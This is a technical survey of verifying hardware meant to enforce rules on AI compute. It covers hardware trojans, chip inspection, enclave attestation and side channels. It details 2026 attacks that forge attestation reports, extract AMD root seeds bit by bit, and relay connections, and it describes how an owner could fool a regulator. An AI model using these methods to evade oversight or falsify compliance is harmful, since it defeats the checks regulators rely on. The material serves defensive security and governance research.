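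Dorschel and colleagues have since shown that this is only partly true. They reanalysed the same images by comparing the positions of vias, the small vertical connections in each cell, and found all 40 changes. But the 2023 team had chosen its replacements at random, and a real attacker would choose them carefully. Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells in the 28 nm library that perform different functions but have identical via patterns, so even sharper images of the vias would not distinguish them. They also found one such pair at 90 nm and one at 40 nm. Most of these pairs are a function and its opposite, such as a cell that passes a signal on and a cell that inverts it.

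They then laid out Ibex, the small processor from Athalye and colleagues' verified signing device, and swapped two cells in the 28 nm version. In simulation, the altered processor treated every program as if it had the highest privileges. They never manufactured it. This trojan has no trigger, so a test that attempts a forbidden operation would expose it.

The designer can prevent these swaps by avoiding the nine cell types involved, so that no cell in the design has a look-alike that an attacker could substitute. This made the 28 nm design only 0.013% larger. It stops only attackers who exchange one cell for another from the same library. Dorschel and colleagues say that "no practical defenses are feasible" against an attacker who can do anything in the factory.

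The chips in these studies were also tiny. The 28 nm images cover 0.96 square millimetres, whereas Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, measures 814. At the same speed, one microscope would take about three and a half years to photograph an H100. The H100's cells are much smaller, so the images would need to be sharper.

### Looking through the back of the chip

Huang wanted a method that leaves the chip working and is cheap enough for ordinary users. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths a little above 1,000 nm, so a digital camera without its infrared filter can photograph the circuits through the back of a chip that is already soldered in place. The chip's package must leave the back of the silicon exposed, as many modern ones do.

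Light of that wavelength can't resolve details much smaller than a micron (1,000 nm). Each pixel in Huang's sharpest image is 1.13 microns wide, while a logic gate in a 28 nm process is about 0.8 microns tall. An inspector can count the memory blocks and estimate their size, but can't identify individual gates or see changes in doping. The A2 trigger, at roughly 2 by 6.4 microns, would cover about ten pixels and probably look like the logic around it.

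To close this gap, Huang suggests combining the infrared images with self-tests. The chip would compute a checksum that depends on its internal state, and a trojan would need extra circuitry to fake the right answer. If the test used enough state, that circuitry would be large enough to see in the images. Huang's rough estimate is that a few bits of state would be enough at 28 nm and that smaller processes would need more.

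X-rays from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a building, can show the transistors without destroying the chip. Few such machines exist, so the chip has to travel, and a courier could swap it after the inspection unless the owner carries it there and back. Secure boot has the same weakness, because code could be changed after it is checked and before it runs.

Huang's method is for owners who don't trust the manufacturer. He observes that people who design devices to control their users put tamper resistance ahead of ease of inspection. A chip that enforces rules about AI would need both. An enclosure that detects tampering would probably also block the camera's view, so inspectors would have to photograph the chip before the factory closed the enclosure.

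### What a sample can establish

When inspection destroys the chip, inspectors can examine only a sample and draw conclusions about the batch. Suppose a fraction f of a large batch contains a trojan, and imaging an affected chip reveals it with probability d. If the inspectors destroy n chips chosen at random, the probability that they find nothing is

(1 − fd)ⁿ.

| Share of chips affected | Chips destroyed | Chance of missing the trojan if d = 1 | Chance if d = 0.7 |
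|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 4% | 11% |
| 1% | 300 | 5% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 74% | 81% |

The value 0.7 is the share of changes that Puschner and colleagues found at 28 nm. A careful attacker could push it much lower.

Sampling works best against a change to the masks, which affects every chip made from them, and worst against a few substituted chips. Sampling would therefore help enforce a rule about very large AI systems, but would do little to protect a key that many devices share. The inspectors have to choose the sample themselves after delivery, or the supplier can give them only unaltered chips.

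Finding no trojan in the sampled chips does not prove that the chip in any particular server is clean. Inspectors could measure the sampled chips' power use and timing before destroying them, then compare the remaining chips with those measurements. Yang and colleagues report that an early method of this kind could detect only trojans that made up at least 0.01% of the circuit, and A2 is about a tenth of that size.

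### Making the chip easier to check

Inspectors have much less to check if the gate is a separate chip. Petrie and Aarne propose a "guarantee processor" that sits in the path of the data entering and leaving the AI chip, so that nobody has to trust how the AI chip works inside. A foundry could make a simple processor like this on a 40 nm or older process, where Puschner and colleagues found every change, though a chip made that way might be too slow for the data rates of a modern AI cluster. Petrie and Aarne also warn that an attacker can disconnect a separate processor more easily than one built into the AI chip, or divert some AI chips before anyone adds the processor.

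An open design gives inspectors a reference to compare their images of the chip with. But Yang and colleagues say that a public specification also makes it easier for an attacker to work out which wires to tap. Openness still seems worthwhile, because a foundry already has the layout and outside inspectors would otherwise have no reference.

In split manufacturing, an untrusted foundry makes the transistors and a trusted one adds some of the wires, so that the untrusted foundry can't tell what the circuit does. Yang and colleagues doubt this would stop A2. Other researchers had reconstructed up to 96% of the missing wires from knowledge of how layout tools work, and A2 alters a stored bit in a part the untrusted foundry makes. Splitting the chip at the lowest layer of wiring might work, but they knew of no manufactured chip that demonstrated this, and somebody would still have to build a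 trusted foundry.

Several independent suppliers could reduce the need for a trusted foundry. Suppose two rival states each made a gate from the same proven design, and the GPU ran a program only if both gates approved it. Getting a forbidden program approved would then take a trojan in both gates, but blocking a permitted one would take a trojan in only one, so either state could shut down the other's data centres. Inspectors would also have to check the circuit that combines the two gates' answers. Finding two independent makers for the GPU itself would be difficult, because very few foundries can produce one.

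### Open roots of trust in production

OpenTitan, a project Google started with several partners, has taken an open root of trust furthest. According to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025), the chip maker Nuvoton had started production by February 2025. In March 2026, Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced that Chromebooks containing the chip were on sale. lowRISC's *OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks* adds that Google expected to install it in data centres later that year. In July 2026, OpenTitan (2026) published plans for a second generation with optional CHERI protection and cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers.

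OpenTitan is a large design to verify. lowRISC's *OpenTitan Introduces New Membership Tiers and Deliverables to Accelerate Deployment* (2026) reports 445,000 lines of SystemVerilog, about 33 times as many as in the circuit description that Athalye and colleagues verified. lowRISC, which runs the project, gives the documents for security certification only to paying members.

A buyer can't see whether Nuvoton's silicon matches the OpenTitan design, even though Google describes that design as fully transparent. In *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*, the German institute Fraunhofer AISEC reports testing engineering and production chips against a strong attacker, which led to several improvements. Those tests are evidence of how well the chips resist attack, but not of whether each cell matches the layout. OpenTitan's main processor is Ibex,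 the design in which Dorschel and colleagues hid their two-cell trojan.

Caliptra, a related open project, is closer to what an AI chip would need, because designers build it into processors, GPUs and AI accelerators. EE World's *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust* cautions that an open specification alone does not get a chip certified or into production. A root of trust built into a GPU is also made with the GPU's advanced process, so its cells are smaller than any in the published inspection studies.

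## Secure enclaves and attestation: how a chip shows what it is running

Distant regulators cannot open every server to see whether it contains a proof-checking chip, so they have to rely on attestation, the chip's signed statement about itself. Cloud companies already offer attestation to customers who want to process private data on rented machines. In 2026, however, researchers published several ways to falsify or misdirect these statements using software alone.

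### What an enclave isolates, and from whom

An operating system can normally read the memory of every program it runs. A cloud server also has a hypervisor, a program that divides the server into several virtual machines and can read the memory of all of them. With a secure enclave, the hardware keeps both the operating system and the hypervisor out of the enclave's memory, in most designs partly by encrypting it.

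| System | What it isolates | Whom it keeps out |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one program | The operating system, the hypervisor and other programs |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | The hypervisor and other virtual machines |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | The hypervisor and other virtual machines |
| NVIDIA confidential computing | Work on a GPU, together with a TDX or SEV-SNP virtual machine | The hypervisor and other users of the server |
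| Apple's Secure Enclave | Keys, passcode checks and fingerprint or face data | The phone's main operating system, and thieves |

SEV-SNP is the current version of the technology that Buhren and Krachenfels attacked with voltage drops. Like TDX, it protects a whole virtual machine, so customers can run existing software in it with few changes.

The systems from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA protect a user from the machine's owner, provided the owner attacks only with software. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, note that the standard threat model generally excludes physical access, which the owner of a data centre has. Apple's Secure Enclave, a small separate processor that runs only Apple's software and manages keys for the phone's owner, instead protects the owner from other people.

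The film industry offers the closest precedent for an enclave that restrains a computer's owner. Software for playing Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on a personal computer had to use SGX, to stop the owner from copying the film. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists three classes of attack on SGX in 2019 and Intel's withdrawal of SGX from consumer processors in 2021.

An enclave protects the program inside it, but it doesn't stop the owner from running a different program outside it. Unless the chip also has a start-up gate that refuses unproven code, a regulator could enforce the rule only by treating every chip that fails to produce a good report as a violation. The regulator would also need a reliable list of all existing chips.

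NVIDIA's GPUs sign reports about their own firmware and settings, but the program that a GPU executes comes from the virtual machine on the main processor. Anyone checking what the GPU is computing therefore also has to rely on Intel's or AMD's attestation.

### Attestation step by step

Suppose a regulator wants to know what a virtual machine on a distant AMD server is running.

1. The chip has a device key. Its fuses hold a secret 256-bit number, the root seed, from which it derives a signing key. AMD issues a certificate for the matching public key.
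2. When the virtual machine starts, the AMD Secure Processor computes a hash of the initial contents of its memory. This hash is called the measurement.
3. The regulator sends a challenge, a random number that nobody has used before. The software in the virtual machine passes it to the secure processor.
4. The secure processor signs a report containing the measurement, the challenge, the machine's settings (such as whether debugging is allowed) and the version numbers of its firmware.
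5. The regulator downloads the chip's certificate from AMD and checks that a chain of signatures connects it to AMD's root key.
6. The regulator compares the measurement with the hash of the software they expect.

The challenge prevents the owner from saving one good report and sending it again every month. Without the final comparison, the regulator would know only that some software was running on a genuine chip. The expected hash usually comes from a developer who publishes the source code in a form that lets others build an identical copy and hash it themselves.

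AMD's earlier chips signed every report with one fixed key. An attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, steal the key and then sign reports for any version. SEV-SNP gives each firmware version its own key. If R is the root seed and H is a hash function, then, leaving out some details, firmware with version number v receives the value

K(v) = H²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(R),

where the exponent is the number of times the chip applies H. Version 3 gets the result of 252 hashes and version 4 the result of 251. Anyone with version 4's value can hash it once more to get version 3's, but nobody can run a hash backwards. Breaking version 3 therefore doesn't help an attacker sign as version 4. Firmware labelled 255 would receive R itself, from which it could compute the keys for every version.

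### Binding a report to a checked proof

SEV-SNP reports have a field that the software in the virtual machine can fill with any data it likes, which is where the challenge goes. A proof checker running in the virtual machine could use the same field. Let p be the hash of the safety policy, c the hash of the program and N the regulator's challenge. If the checker accepts the proof, it puts

H(p, c, N)

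in the field and requests a report. The owner sends the regulator this report and the value c. The regulator already knows p and N, so they can recompute the hash and compare. The measurement in the same report identifies the checker. The regulator now has evidence that a checker they trust has accepted the program with hash c under policy p. They don't need to see the program or the proof, which would matter to a company that regards both as trade secrets.

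This does not yet show that the accepted program is the one that runs. The checker would have to start the program itself, from the copy it had checked, and be unable to start any other. The regulator would also still take the following on trust:

- AMD certifies only real chips, and nobody has stolen its root key.
- Nobody has extracted the root seed from this particular chip.
- The secure processor's firmware and the main processor's microcode, the built-in code that helps it carry out instructions, measure and isolate the virtual machine correctly. AMD published part of the secure processor's source code in 2023, but source code is not a proof.
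- The software keeps working as it should after it starts, although the measurement covers only the initial contents of memory.

Research published in 2026 broke all but the first of these assumptions on at least some AMD chips.

### A genuine chip that signs a false report

AMD's server processors consist of several pieces of silicon joined by an internal network, the Infinity Fabric, which routes each memory request according to a set of rules. The circuit board's start-up firmware supplies some of these rules, because the board's maker knows which devices are connected. AMD's threat model treats this firmware as potentially hostile. When the firmware has finished, it should send the secure processor a request to lock the rules.

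In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) found that the secure processor never checked whether the rules were locked. They altered the firmware to skip the request to lock them, which let them change the rules later. They also found that when the secure processor wrote to main memory, the fabric first applied the rules for devices such as network cards. They could make the secure processor's writes disappear by setting a device rule to cover part of main memory.

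SEV-SNP depends on a table in main memory that determines who may access each page. The secure processor fills in the table when SEV-SNP starts. In one attack, the secure processor's entries never reached the table, so it kept whatever the attacker had put there, and the secure processor still reported a successful start. The hypervisor could then change memory it should not have been able to access.

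To forge a report, Schlüter and colleagues started an honest virtual machine and copied its measurement, which the secure processor stores encrypted in main memory. They then started an altered virtual machine and replaced its measurement with the copy. The secure processor signed a report containing the honest measurement. The attack worked every time. An owner could use it to pass off any program as the approved proof checker, and the false checker could then report that it had accepted any program the owner chose.

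An attacker could also wait until the customer had received a correct report and then switch on debugging, which lets the hypervisor read and write all of the virtual machine's memory. A single encrypted bit controls this setting. Overwriting the encrypted data has an even chance of flipping the bit, and the attacker can try again without the virtual machine detecting it. In 1,006 experiments, flipping the bit took an average of 1.97 tries and about 1.6 milliseconds.

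The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the start-up firmware, which a data centre's owner has, but doesn't need physical access. Schlüter and colleagues tested one Zen 5 processor. They recommended that the secure processor check or set the lock itself, then rebuild its own map of memory. AMD has since released patches for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

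A formal proof of the secure processor's firmware, like the one for Komodo's monitor, might not have prevented this, because such a proof normally assumes that a write to memory reaches memory. It would have exposed the missing check only if the model had included the routing rules. This was not the only such oversight. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) changed the addresses of internal devices, such as the power-management unit, which made the secure processor write values that the attacker controlled.

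Nobody knows whether Intel's TDX has a similar flaw, because Intel publishes too little about its memory routing for Schlüter and colleagues to test it. Google had earlier reviewed TDX and found no weakness to hostile start-up firmware, but complained about the lack of specifications and source code. Sardar's *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms* models TDX's initialisation phase as well as its attestation protocol, whereas earlier work had modelled only the protocol. The integrity, freshness and secrecy properties failed when this fuller model trusted only the components that Intel says are trusted.

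### A true report about a program that goes wrong

StackWarp interferes with the program after attestation, without changing the attestation report. Many processors let two programs share one physical core, a feature called hyperthreading. Each program has a stack, an area of memory that holds temporary values and the addresses its functions return to. A stack pointer marks the program's current place in the stack. AMD's processors update this pointer with a special circuit called the stack engine.

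Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026), in *StackWarp*, found an undocumented setting that switches the stack engine on and off. The two halves of a core do not stay properly synchronised when this setting changes. A hypervisor running on one half can therefore move the stack pointer of a virtual machine on the other half by a chosen distance of up to 640 bytes.

They used this to log in to a protected virtual machine without the password in 7 of 10 attempts. In another test, an ordinary user gained full administrator rights in 16 of 20 attempts. Each attempt took less than eight seconds, and failed attempts did not crash anything, so an attacker could keep trying. They also recovered a private cryptographic key from a single faulty signature.

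In the password attack, a function returned to the wrong place with a value that the program treated as success. The same method could probably make a proof checker accept a false proof, even if the checker itself had been proved correct, because the correctness proof would depend on the assumption that only the checker's own instructions move its stack pointer. The measurement would still be correct, because the virtual machine loaded exactly the software it should have.

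Zhang and colleagues found the synchronisation fault in all eight AMD processors they tested, from Zen 1 to Zen 5, but saw no equivalent effect on an Intel processor with TDX. The attack requires control of the hypervisor and works only with hyperthreading on. The Hacker News reports that AMD released microcode updates in July and October 2025, before the details became public, and that Zhang advises operators with especially strict requirements to turn hyperthreading off for now.

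AMD rated StackWarp as medium severity and described the attacker as having administrator privileges. Fabricked also has a medium score, 5.9 out of 10. These ratings make some sense for a cloud customer, who is at risk only if the cloud company is dishonest or someone has broken into its systems. But they are misleading for a chip meant to restrain its owner, because the owner has administrator privileges from the start.

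### A stolen seed

Shen and Qin used only software to extract the root seed from Milan, the first generation of AMD's EPYC server processors to support SEV-SNP. Buhren and Krachenfels had needed wires and a voltage glitch to get such seeds. With the seed, Shen and Qin could sign reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD had not yet released.

The attack began with a flaw in the code that AMD permanently stored in the chip's ROM. This code checks the signature on encrypted firmware but doesn't check the decrypted result. Every Milan chip uses the same key to protect the decryption process. An attacker who obtains this key from one chip can make correctly signed firmware decrypt into their own code, which the secure processor then runs.

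AMD had briefly acknowledged this flaw in 2021 and contained it with the versioned keys. The method works only on old firmware, and old firmware receives only old keys. Shen and Qin got around this by attacking the fuses. AMD had blocked software from reading the root seed there, but not from writing to it. They describe two ways to exploit this:

- The attacker writes the hash of their own public key into spare fuses. The chip then accepts firmware that the attacker has signed and labelled version 255, and that firmware receives the root seed.
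- The attacker sets one bit of the seed to 1 and restarts the chip. If the chip's derived key changes, the bit used to be 0, and if not, it was already 1. Repeating this for all 256 bits reveals the original seed.

The bit-by-bit method leaves every bit of the seed stored in the chip set to 1, so the chip can no longer sign valid reports. But the chip can still run programs, and an ordinary computer with a copy of the original seed can sign reports in its place. This would work very well for an owner who wants to deceive a regulator.

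The attacker needs full control of the server's software and the ability to rewrite its firmware. Shen and Qin rewrote the firmware through the board's remote-management controller. They reported the fuse problem to AMD in April 2026. AMD replied that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attacker must first exploit the older ROM flaw.

AMD is right that one attack depends on the other, but this offers little protection. Nobody can change the ROM of an existing Milan chip, and the chip cannot reject the old firmware, so the ROM flaw will remain exploitable as long as these chips are in use. Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors also check a hash of the decrypted firmware, which prevents this attack. Intel's attestation keys have leaked too, through a side channel in the Foreshadow attack of 2018 and through the memory connection in TEE.fail.

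### A true report about the wrong machine

A genuine attestation report is of little use if it comes from a different machine than the one receiving the data. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, normally uses a certificate to identify the server. Attested TLS adds an attestation report so that the client knows it is "talking directly to the attested workload" (Kolga and Albers, 2026, *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link*).

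*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses two designs, one from Intel and one proposed as an internet standard. Both send attestation evidence instead of the usual certificate. The client learns that the machine is genuine and runs the right software, but not whose machine it is. An attacker who has compromised one genuine machine can therefore divert the connection to it. The compromised machine may be in the same data centre as the intended one or in another (Sardar, 2025).

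Attestation can also fail through a relay attack, in which the client verifies a report from the right server but sends its encrypted data to an attacker who can read it. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Bu and colleagues (2026) used ProVerif, a tool that searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols, to examine seven ways of tying a report to a connection while the connection is being set up. They found that none of them prevents a relay attack. To exploit the published vulnerability, which is in software from Cocos AI, an attacker must extract the server's temporary key for the connection. The vulnerability has a severity score of 7.5, higher than Fabricked's.

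SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the affected products. The proposed standard's authors withdrew their draft in July 2026, and Edgeless Systems published a security advisory six days later. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the research broke one way of tying attestation to a connection, not confidential computing as a whole. Anjuna sells a competing design, but the distinction is fair because neither attack on the protocol depends on a fault in the processor's attestation.

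Attesting after the connection opens, and including a secret that only its two ends share, stops relaying. The client also needs ordinary proof of the server's identity to detect a diversion. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a system that ties the report to the current connection, keeps the separate identity check and works with existing applications.

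In *TEE Anchor* (2026), the organisation that runs a machine vouches for it. The paper argues that diversion is dangerous only if it leads to a machine that someone can attack physically, because it assumes that keys leak only through physical attacks. Shen and Qin's attack contradicts that assumption for Milan. A regulator who suspects the operator also could not rely on the operator to vouch for its own machines.

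A company could use the same gap to deceive a regulator. It could keep a few compliant machines in one building, use them to answer every challenge, and do forbidden work in another. The reports would be fresh and correctly signed. To prevent this, the regulator would have to check the chip's identity number in each report against a list and require every chip on the list to answer separately. Even then, the regulator would not know where each chip was.

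### What patches and revocation can repair

Revoking a key means verifiers stop accepting its signatures. A maker can publish a list of revoked certificates, or issue new firmware and tell verifiers to reject reports from older versions.

Raising the required version works well against Fabricked and StackWarp because neither attack reveals the root seed, so the old firmware cannot compute the patched firmware's key. An owner who refuses to install the patch can still use Fabricked to forge a measurement, but not the new version number. Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, and the public advisory followed in April 2026. A regulator still could not tell afterwards whether an older report from an affected chip was true.

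A new version does not help once the root seed has leaked, because the thief can compute the new version's key as well. The chip's certificate then has to be revoked. But a forged report looks like a genuine one, so a regulator may not know which chips have lost their seeds. It could reject every Milan chip, which would penalize honest owners, or accept them all and risk being deceived. Since AMD decided to take no action, verifiers have to make this choice themselves.

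A complete list of chips would limit the damage from each theft. Each chip has a different root seed, so if the regulator accepts only one answer per chip, a stolen seed can stand in for only one chip. An owner who wanted to hide the work of 10,000 chips would need 10,000 seeds. But the owner could steal them in parallel, because the attack is software that can run on many servers at once. Assuming, for illustration, that a restart takes five minutes, the bit-by-bit method takes about 21 hours, whether the owner attacks one server or all of them together.

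Revocation also helps a regulator less than it helps a cloud customer. The customer can avoid most of the danger by refusing to send data to a machine with a revoked key. But the machine's owner can still run anything on the chip, even though they can no longer prove what it is running. Revocation would stop the computation only if the chip needed regular permission from outside to keep working and enforced that requirement with a mechanism the owner had not already broken.

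AMD cannot issue an update that protects a regulator against AMD itself. Whoever holds the company's root key can certify a chip that doesn't exist, and a rival government might expect American authorities to demand such a false certificate. SC Media reports that researchers and Germany's federal cybersecurity agency question whether confidential computing can provide real digital sovereignty, since users still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Two states could each install their own key and require both signatures on every report, but both keys would be in the same chip and depend on the same firmware.

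## Side channels: how a correct computation reveals its secrets

An attestation key is useful only while it stays secret, but an attacker can sometimes recover it by measuring a chip that is working as designed. A side channel is an unintended signal, such as timing or power use, that reveals secret data. Side channels threaten the keys that sign attestation reports, decrypt firmware and protect a company's model weights. They pose little threat to the proof checker's decision, because checking a proof need not involve any secrets.

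### Why a proof of correctness can miss a leak

A functional specification usually states what a program must output but not how long it may take. Suppose a chip obeys a command only if it comes with the right 16-byte authentication code. The program compares the submitted code with the right one byte by byte and stops at the first difference. It always gives the correct answer, but a guess with a correct first byte takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker can therefore find the first byte in at most 256 tries, then the second, and so on, which takes at most 4,096 tries in total instead of up to 2¹²⁸. Around 2007, hobbyists used this method to install an old, vulnerable version of the Xbox 360's software.

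*Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) explains that refinement proofs can also miss leaks. A specification may let the processor respond to an interrupt (a request for attention from a device) after any instruction. A processor that responds immediately when a secret bit is 1 and waits when it is 0 satisfies this specification, so the refinement proof succeeds even though the timing reveals the bit.

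### Timing and shared caches

In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that timing could reveal the private keys of widely used encryption systems. A simple program for RSA signatures works through the key one bit at a time. It squares a number at every step and does an extra multiplication only when the bit is 1. An attacker using Kocher's method guesses the bits in order, keeping the guesses that best fit how the total time varies from message to message.

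Caches create a less obvious timing difference. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Reading from it takes a few processor cycles, while reading from main memory can take hundreds. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) describes a program that reads memory at a secret address and then at an address the attacker chooses. If both addresses lie in the same 32-byte block, the second read is fast. By trying different addresses, the attacker can learn all of the secret address except its last five bits, which give only the position within a block.

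An attacker who shares memory with the victim doesn't need to time the victim. The attacker removes a shared location from the cache, lets the victim run, and then times their own read of that location. A fast read means the victim used the location.

### Speculative execution

Fast processors don't wait to find out which way a program will branch. They guess, run ahead, and discard the results if the guess was wrong. The discarded instructions leave the program's registers unchanged, but the data they fetched can stay in the cache. Spectre, an attack that Kocher and others published in January 2018, exploits this. A simplified version of Reineke's example looks like this:

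```
1   if input ≥ size of A, go to 4
2   y := A[input]
3   z := B[y]
4   return
```

If the attacker supplies an input beyond the end of A, the processor may mispredict the branch at line 1 and run lines 2 and 3 anyway. Line 2 then fetches a secret from outside the array, and line 3 reads a location in B that depends on the secret. The processor discards y and z, but the attacker can time reads of B to find out which part of it is in the cache.

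This program could carry a valid proof of memory safety in Necula and Lee's system, provided B has a cell for every value in A. Their abstract machine runs one instruction at a time, without speculation. A chip that accepted such proofs from strangers would therefore need either a processor that prevents these leaks or a policy that covers speculation.

Unlike Spectre, Foreshadow, published later in 2018, does not rely on finding suitable code in the victim. On the affected Intel processors, an attacker could mark a page of an SGX enclave's memory as absent and then try to read it. The read failed, but the instructions after it could briefly use any of the page's data held in the processor's fastest cache. Those instructions accessed one of 256 memory locations, one for each possible value of a byte, and the attacker could work out the byte by timing accesses to each location.

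Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019) report in *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* that their attack could read an enclave's secrets even if the enclave's code had no flaw and was not running. They extracted the private attestation key from the enclave Intel had written to sign SGX reports, then used it to sign counterfeit reports, which Intel's attestation service approved. To protect users' privacy, SGX reports did not reveal which machine had signed them, so one stolen key could sign for any number of fake machines until Intel revoked it. Even a regulator with a complete list of chips could not have detected the fakes by counting responses.

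Intel's repairs did not stop all such attacks. *CacheOut* (2020) describes one that worked on a machine resistant to the earlier attacks, and mentions follow-up work that extracted genuine attestation keys from an older desktop computer.

Researchers were still getting past the defences in 2025 and 2026. In each attack below, the attacker starts without administrator rights on the host.

| Attack | Processor in the demonstration | Where the attacker starts | What leaked | Bytes per second |
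|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMScape (September 2025) | AMD Zen 4 | A rented virtual machine | Disk-encryption keys in the host's memory | 32 |
| TONTOU (August 2026) | AMD Zen 2 | An ordinary program | Password hashes | About 5 |
| Branch Target Reuse (September 2026) | Two recent Intel cores | An ordinary program | The administrator's password hash | About 5,500 |

All three manipulate the branch predictor, the circuit that makes the guesses. VMScape's discoverers, from ETH Zurich, say that the predictor in every AMD Zen processor, including Zen 5, cannot distinguish the host from its guests (quoted in Openwall, 2025). They expect that clearing the predictor selectively would stop the attack with little loss of speed (Semiconductor Engineering, 2025).

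TONTOU defeats defences that clear or isolate the predictor before sensitive code runs. Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack* explains that an attacker can use a well-timed interrupt to corrupt the predictor again in the short gap between its clearing and its next use. This resembles the gap between checking a program and running it. The attack found and leaked the password file in 5 of 10 runs. AMD has released a patch, while Intel plans no further defence because it thinks real attacks would depend on too many conditions.

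Branch Target Reuse affects compilers that produce machine code while a program runs, including the Linux kernel's packet-filter compiler. The processor retains a jump target after the compiler has replaced the code there. According to TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks*, the same bytes can mean different instructions if execution starts partway through an instruction. The processor can therefore briefly run a sequence of instructions that isn't in any program that has been checked.

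These speeds are low, but fast enough to steal a key. At 5 bytes per second, an attacker who has located a 32-byte key can read it in under seven seconds, though errors would require reading it more than once. Reading 100 gigabytes of model weights would take about 200 days at the highest speed in the table and a century at VMScape's. A thief would do better to steal the key that encrypts the weights and copy the encrypted file.

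An owner who attacks their own chip can also use methods that require control of the hypervisor. *SKYFALL* describes one for AMD processors. The cache saves time by predicting where data is from a short hash of its address, and different addresses can have the same hash. Privileged software can exploit these collisions to recover the state of a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP, decrypted microcode, and memory reserved for the computer's most privileged management code.

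### What leaks from GPUs

The recent GPU attacks mostly reveal what kind of work someone is doing. *NVBleed* (2025) measures delays on NVLink, the connection between Nvidia's GPUs, and uses them to tell 18 scientific and AI programs apart. Some leakage crossed between virtual machines on Google's cloud.

*PAGE404* (2026) examines Nvidia's GH200, which combines a GPU with a conventional processor and moves memory pages between them automatically. Nvidia lets a cloud company divide a GPU into isolated partitions for different customers. A program in one partition could identify the work running in another with about 90% accuracy or better, and estimate how many tokens (pieces of text) a language model had processed with an average error of 4.6. A regulator might use such signals to check what a chip is doing, although an owner could disguise them by adding other work.

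Both papers also describe covert channels, in which the sender leaks data on purpose. *PAGE404* reports sending 8,100 bits per second between isolated partitions, with 4% errors, and *NVBleed* reports over 70,000 between two GPUs, with 4.78% errors. Before error correction, these rates amount to about 87 and 750 megabytes a day. Such channels are a serious obstacle to Bayesian Investor's suggestion of training an unproven network on hardware that provably lets nothing out, because the proof would have to cover every shared circuit whose delays another program can measure.

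### Power use and electromagnetic emission

Transistors use more energy when they switch than when they don't, so a chip's power consumption depends on the data it processes. In 1999 Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun published differential power analysis, which can extract a key even when the effect of one bit is far smaller than the noise. The attacker records the power used in many encryptions and guesses a small part of the key. The attacker then uses the guess to predict one bit inside each encryption, sorts the recordings into two groups by that bit, and compares the groups' averages. If the guess is right, the averages differ at the moment when the chip handles the bit. If the guess is wrong, the sorting is nearly random and the difference mostly disappears.

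Averaging N recordings reduces the noise by a factor of √N. If the noise is 100 times as large as the signal, an attacker needs some multiple of 10,000 recordings, which can sometimes be collected in seconds.

A small coil near the chip can pick up similar information from the chip's electromagnetic field. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security firm NinjaLab used this method to recover a signing key from a YubiKey, a device that people use to log in to websites. Roche had to physically possess the device and open it. The weakness had been in the chip maker's cryptographic library for 14 years and had gone unnoticed through about 80 certifications at the highest levels.

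Physical access isn't always necessary. In 2020 Moritz Lipp and others used software to read the energy meter built into Intel's processors and recovered keys from SGX enclaves. The owner of an AI chip can take measurements through physical access or software, and can also study the pattern of the chip's encrypted memory traffic.

### Constant-time code and leakage contracts

Programmers prevent timing leaks by writing constant-time code, in which secrets must not affect which branch the program takes, which memory addresses it uses, or the inputs to any instruction whose duration varies. Such code may still take longer on some public inputs than on others.

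Suppose a program returns 23 if the secret bit s is 1 and 42 if it is 0. An ordinary "if" statement would leak s on most processors. The program could compute 42 − 19 × s instead, but some processors multiply by zero faster than by other numbers, so the leak would return. A safer version uses XOR (written ⊕), which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Let m be a number whose bits are all equal to s. Then

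42 ⊕ (m AND 61)

is 42 when s = 0 and 23 when s = 1, and the processor executes the same simple instructions either way.

Whether code is constant-time depends on the processor. Lau and colleagues note that HACL\*, a library of formally verified cryptography, assumes that multiplying whole numbers takes constant time, which is false on some Arm and Intel-compatible chips. Processor manufacturers rarely guarantee anything about timing in their manuals.

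A hardware-software contract would fill this gap by stating what a processor may reveal about each instruction. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, proposed a framework for writing such contracts. Let C(p, s) be the list of everything the contract allows program p to reveal when its secret is s, and T(p, s) what an attacker can observe on the real processor. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every program and every pair of secrets,

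C(p, s₁) = C(p, s₂) implies T(p, s₁) = T(p, s₂).

The programmer then only has to show that C(p, s) is the same for every secret. Reineke's example is a processor whose division takes 32 cycles, or 1 cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. The processor's contract must allow the divisor to leak but not the number being divided. A designer could remove that leak by making every division take 32 cycles, but this would slow down programs that handle no secrets.

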